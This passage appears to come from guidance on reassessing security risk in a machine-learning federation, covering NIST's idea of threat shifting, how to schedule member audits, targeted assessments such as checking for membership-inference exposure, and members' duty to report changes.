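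New controls are also a reason to reassess, because attackers adapt to them. An attacker may wait longer, choose another target, spend more or change its method, which NIST calls threat shifting. For example, strict vetting may lead someone who would have registered a fake company to hijack a real one instead. The assessment should then lower the score for fake members and raise it for hijacked ones.

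A full audit after every event would be impractical. If a federation has sixty members who stay four years on average, and it replaces those who leave, about 15 leave and 15 join each year. At five weeks per audit, these 30 changes would take 150 weeks of work. The operator could instead admit and release members on two fixed dates a year, which would also hide each departure among others. Between those dates, it could use what NIST calls a targeted assessment, which answers one narrow question, such as whether a new customer can run membership tests on the model.

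The operator will not see every event on the list. A member may discover an intruder, change owners or replace its software without telling anyone. The federation's agreement should require members to report such events within a set time. An open federation may have no agreement to enforce, so its assessment should assume that some of these events have already happened.
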